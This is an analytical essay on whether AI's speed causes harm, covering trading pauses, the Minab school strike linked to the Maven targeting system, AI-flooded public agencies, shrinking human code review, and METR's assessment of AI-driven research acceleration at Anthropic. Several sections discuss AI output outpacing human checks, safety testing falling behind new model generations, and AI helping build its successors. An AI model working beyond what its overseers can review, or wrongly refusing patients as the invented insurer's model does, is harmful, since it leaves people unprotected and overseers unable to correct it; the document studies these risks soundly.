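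The evidence from 1987 is harder to interpret. Carlson reports that share prices in New York began to rebound after the Chicago exchange suspended trading in share-index futures at 12:15 on 20 October, then fell again when futures trading resumed just after 1:00. The timing suggests that futures trading was pushing share prices down, but companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares, and the Federal Reserve had promised that morning to support the financial system. Expecting a pause can also cause harm. The day before, rumours that the New York exchange might close had prompted more selling, because traders feared they would be unable to sell later.

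A pause also can't prevent a price fall that has a good reason. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after important news. If a company has really lost half its value, a longer pause will only postpone the fall in its share price. When the same harm occurs after a delay, speed was not necessary for it.

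To test whether speed alone creates a risk, investigators should run the system more slowly rather than switch it off. An automatic cut-off at Knight's $2 million limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss, but that doesn't show that speed caused the loss, because switching off a faulty system ends the harm at any speed. If the invented insurer ran its model at the clerks' pace, for example, the model would still refuse the same patients because of the layout of their forms. The delay would help them only if somebody used the time to check the refusals.

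A regulator could test AI trading agents in a simulated market by varying speed and similarity separately. Suppose she gives the agents the same misleading news each time and measures how far prices fall:

| | Agents use different models | Agents use the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent waits a random time of up to four hours | 2% | 3% |
| Agents act at once | 3% | 15% |

Acting at once adds one percentage point to the fall when the models differ, and sharing a model adds one point when the agents wait. Combining the two adds another 15 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 11 points, so either a random delay or a wider choice of models would prevent most of the fall. These invented results would not show that AI was responsible. To test that, the regulator would have to replace the agents with simple programs that sell at once whenever the news contains certain words. If prices again fell by 15%, fast and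 similar automation would be enough to explain the crash. If they fell by only 4% because the news didn't contain the words that trigger most of the programs, she would have to look at how the agents had interpreted the news.

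## Judging risk when AI works faster than people can check

When an organisation's AI system produces more than its checkers can read, the organisation can add checkers, slow the system down, shorten each check or let some work through unchecked. Slowing the system down helps only if somebody uses the extra time to check its work. If the organisation could have added checkers or slowed the system down and chose not to, that choice helped to cause every mistake a proper check would have caught.

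Simple arithmetic sometimes shows whether an organisation had this choice. Suppose the invented insurer's model recommends 20,000 refusals a year. Reviewing each one for a minute takes about 333 hours, while reviewing each for ten minutes takes about 3,333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. For less than two extra salaries, the insurer could have done the longer reviews despite the model's speed, and caught 1,500 wrongful refusals that cost patients their treatment.

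It is harder to tell how much choice an institution had if it was acting in a war, was a public agency legally required to read its mail, or was an AI company whose models help build their successors.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, a military targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

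The deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are much more certain than the cause of the mistake. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. All three could be true at once. Outdated intelligence can mislead a planner whatever tools she uses. An ignored warning means that somebody knew about the danger and the people in charge did not act. Over-reliance on AI requires both a system that gave bad advice and people who trusted it too much, so it would make the deaths a joint harm.

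Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if Maven contributed to the strike, because a program that correctly processes an outdated record will still recommend an outdated target.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). We can't tell from his first point how long that human had or what information they saw. His second point is not a denial, since it leaves open whether Claude played a role.

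### What 1,000 targets in a day can show

One thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole operation. The time available to check each target depends on how many teams were working in parallel, so the average alone doesn't show that nobody could have checked them.

| Teams working around the clock | Targets per team | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
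| 10 | 100 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 20 | 72 minutes |
| 200 | 5 | 4.8 hours |

The table also assumes that all the checking happened on the day. If planners had vetted 800 of the targets before the war, 50 teams would have had six hours for each of the other 200. But vetting targets early is risky because the files go out of date. An analyst who spends a week on a building in 2024 will still miss a school that opens there in 2025. Planners can therefore have ample time for each target and still make a terrible mistake, and the more work they did in advance, the more plausible it is that outdated intelligence explains the mistake.

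Commanders may have good reasons to strike quickly on the first day of a war, since missile launchers can move and the advantage of surprise fades. Those reasons are weaker for a building, which will still be there after someone gets a new photograph. If haste caused the mistake, commanders could probably have slowed down only for fixed sites. A government that plans an attack can also train more analysts beforehand, which commanders could not have done overnight.

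### Separating old intelligence from rushed review

An investigator with access to the military's records could test both explanations.

| Record | Evidence of outdated intelligence | Evidence of rushed review |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images and reports in the target file | Everything in the file predates the school | A recent image in the file showed a school |
| Times when each person opened and approved the file | Long reviews that still missed the school | Approval within seconds, or many approvals at once |
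| Warnings and who received them | Nobody had updated the file after learning of the school | A warning reached an approver who had no time to read it |
| Maven's output and the data it used | Maven repeated an old entry | Maven flagged a doubt that nobody followed up |
| Staffing plans and requests | Too few people kept target files up to date | Commanders refused requests for more reviewers or a slower pace |

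She could also give the original file to several analysts who don't know what happened and let each spend two hours on it. If almost all of them approve the strike, more time would not have saved the children unless the original reviewers could have used it to get new information. If most of them notice the school, the original reviewers lacked time, care or both.

Neither result would settle what AI contributed. People can make this kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the director of the CIA later blamed the mistake partly on databases that lacked the embassy's correct location. But Maven might have contributed by making the strike happen sooner. If an older process could handle only 100 targets a day, it might not have reached the school until the tenth day, by which time somebody might have updated the file or acted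 on a warning. To test this, the investigator would need to know the order in which planners would have struck the same targets without Maven.

A coder using the replacement questions for incident databases would have to label the Minab strike "cannot tell" for now. If the Pentagon finds that staff with older tools would have approved the same target from the same file, the label should be "amplified institutional harm". It should be "joint harm" if the mistake required both a recommendation that only an AI system would have made and a review too hurried to catch it.

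### Agencies that have to read everything

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that public agencies rely on the effort of writing to keep the number of comments, appeals and records requests within what officials can read. AI lets one person produce thousands of different, plausible submissions with almost no effort, and the law often requires an agency to process them all.

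A fairly small increase in submissions can overwhelm an office that is already close to its limit. Suppose officials can read 1,000 submissions a week and receive 900, so there is almost no wait. If AI raises the number they receive by two thirds, to 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a week. After a year it reaches 26,000, and the wait for a new submission is six months and still growing.

The agency has less choice than the insurer. It cannot slow the public's submissions, and the legislature decides how many officials it can pay. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are wary of the obvious remedies. Officials could use AI to sort the submissions, but then the program's mistakes would determine who gets a hearing. Fees and complicated forms would reduce the number of submissions, mostly by keeping out people with less money or time. The researchers prefer systems in which people vote on short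 statements instead of sending free text, and panels of randomly chosen citizens. Both would need a reliable way to confirm that each participant is a real person.

Their own evidence suggests that this harm is mainly amplified. Activists did not need AI to flood local election offices with public records requests after the 2020 American election, and jurisdictions such as Maricopa County had to divert staff from running elections to deal with them. AI-written submissions may be harder to process, because an official can deal with 10,000 identical letters after reading one but would have to read each of 10,000 different letters. But a rich enough campaign could always have paid people to write different letters.

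Their argument rests on writing getting easier and on precedents like Maricopa, not on a count of how many submissions AI now writes. They do show that testing a model's answers one at a time would miss the problem, because each submission could be honest, polite and lawful.

### Twice the code, with less human review

Software companies have much better records than public agencies. Programmers propose each change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague usually reviews before the change goes in. If the change causes trouble, somebody can *revert* it, restoring the earlier code.

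*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by letting work bypass them.

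Before the order, people reviewed 89 of every 100 changes, and 11 went through without human review. With twice the output and the later review rate, people would review 136 of 200 changes and leave 64. They would review more changes in total, but the number that nobody had read would rise almost sixfold.

The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly across the company. He and colleagues estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer made 1.8 times as many changes and 1.4 times as many reverts. A developer who previously made 100 changes and reverted five would now make 180 and revert seven, so the share would fall from 5% to 3.9%. There would still be two more faulty changes than before, which matters to anyone they affect.

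These results are good evidence that human review can drop sharply without a matching rise in visible faults, but weaker evidence about hidden ones. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The AI reviewers may also miss some of the mistakes that AI authors make, since language models share errors.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from early 2024, when AI agents did not yet commonly write code. Reviewers may be paying less attention, as the paper suggests, but they would also write fewer comments per line if changes had become longer and more repetitive. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, typically by 8.1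 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. This suggests that the gap came more from the habits of some prolific contributors than from AI-written code itself.

The company that He and colleagues studied had a choice, because its managers set the target that its reviewers could not keep up with. If an unread change later causes serious harm, the order to double output will be one of the causes.

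### Why AI companies watch the speed of their own research

AI companies also use AI to develop better AI, and two of them treat the speed of that work as a danger sign. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it produces a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps up that pace for several months.

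*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions of Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and the automation of research by AI must be a plausible reason for the increase. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found the original wording unclear, and has since issued another version of the policy, effective from 8 July.

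The thresholds matter because testing a model and building safeguards for it take time, though neither threshold describes a harm. Suppose a safety team needs six weeks to test each generation of models. If a new generation arrives every 20 weeks, the team has 14 weeks to spare. At Anthropic's threshold, a generation arrives every ten weeks and the team still keeps up. At OpenAI's, one arrives every four weeks, so after 24 weeks the developers have built six generations and the team has tested four. The gap keeps growing unless the company hires more testers, automates the tests or waits for the team to catch up.

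### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

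METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure. It compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
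| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. The overall judgment also covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the findings may not apply to more complex work without clear answers.

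METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). That would meet Anthropic's second condition only if the condition requires AI to explain most of the doubling rather than all of it.

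Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that someone looking only at published models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on models that the public has not seen.

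METR's work is also a check that can only be done so fast. If its estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress during those 11 weeks as it used to make in 22 weeks.

### A threshold met on expectations

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. A confidential version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

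In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the uncertainty runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so "about two" would have been a more informative public statement than "less than two". METR had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

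On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Its policy allows either basis. The wording let Anthropic say it had met the threshold without agreeing that it had already done so in the summer. Four days earlier, Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, had concluded that the company had probably already crossed it.

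The acceleration of the researchers themselves must be much greater than twofold, on Cotra's account. Progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power. If the growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight:

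rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, a threefold improvement therefore needs nine times the labour, and a twofold improvement needs four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. The calculation starts from Anthropic's report that it merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the assumptions, including that a line of code is as useful as it was before.

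The size of this effect matters for judging whether people could have produced the same acceleration. Cotra argues that Anthropic probably could not have matched it by hiring more people, however many it hired, because ten people working together do not do ten times as much useful work per hour as one. If that is right, the acceleration is specific to AI, even though the company chose to pursue it. But more computing power might also have doubled the pace, and that would have been an older and more expensive kind of acceleration.

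Anthropic could also slow down, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development. Brinsa reports that in September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, so it has a strong reason to continue. If its testing didn't keep up and an untested model did harm, competition would explain the company's decision to continue, but that decision would still be a cause of the harm.

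### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own research had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

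A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two accounts could both be true if the effect became visible only in November, or if AI made a large contribution that kept progress at its usual rate as research became harder. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend. Google DeepMind's October report is a good reason not to assume that what METR found at Anthropic is happening everywhere.

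### Whether institutions still set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think people who fear the speed of AI confuse invention with use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own pace. Factories needed nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

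Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make organisations and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so faster research does not in itself worry them much.

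Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every AI decision. They think requiring approval usually turns the human into a rubber stamp or lets a less safe competitor win. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse. The software company in He and colleagues' study comes fairly close to this, because its developers could undo a bad change. Nobody can undo an air strike, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

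The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so the usual obstacles to adoption hardly apply to them.

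Evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of much of the economy. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Most of the extra work had not reached users as finished products. Google DeepMind still needs human help with most code changes, which also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

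Their case is weaker for the institutions that the AI Futures Project singled out. METR found a doubling inside an AI company and no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The campaign in Iran used AI for one of the most consequential tasks there is. The claim that risk comes mainly from using AI, not developing it, is hard to reconcile with the breach at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal tests. The software company's experience also shows that managers can remove an institutional speed limit just by ordering staff to go faster.

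The AI Futures Project also makes the much stronger prediction that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and overcome the remaining limits. One doubling does not establish this, and a few more years of gradual change would not refute it, because the group's own model shows growth getting steadily faster without a sudden jump. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar point about Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, which is that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier ones.

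A better test is whether the acceleration compounds. If Anthropic's models keep getting more capable and the company's pace rises from twice the old rate to three or four times, limits on research inside AI companies are probably weak. If it stays near twice the old rate, something other than the models' ability is holding it back, such as computing power, new ideas getting harder to find, or the time people take to check the results. The public can apply this test only if evaluators can publish more of their evidence than METR could in November.
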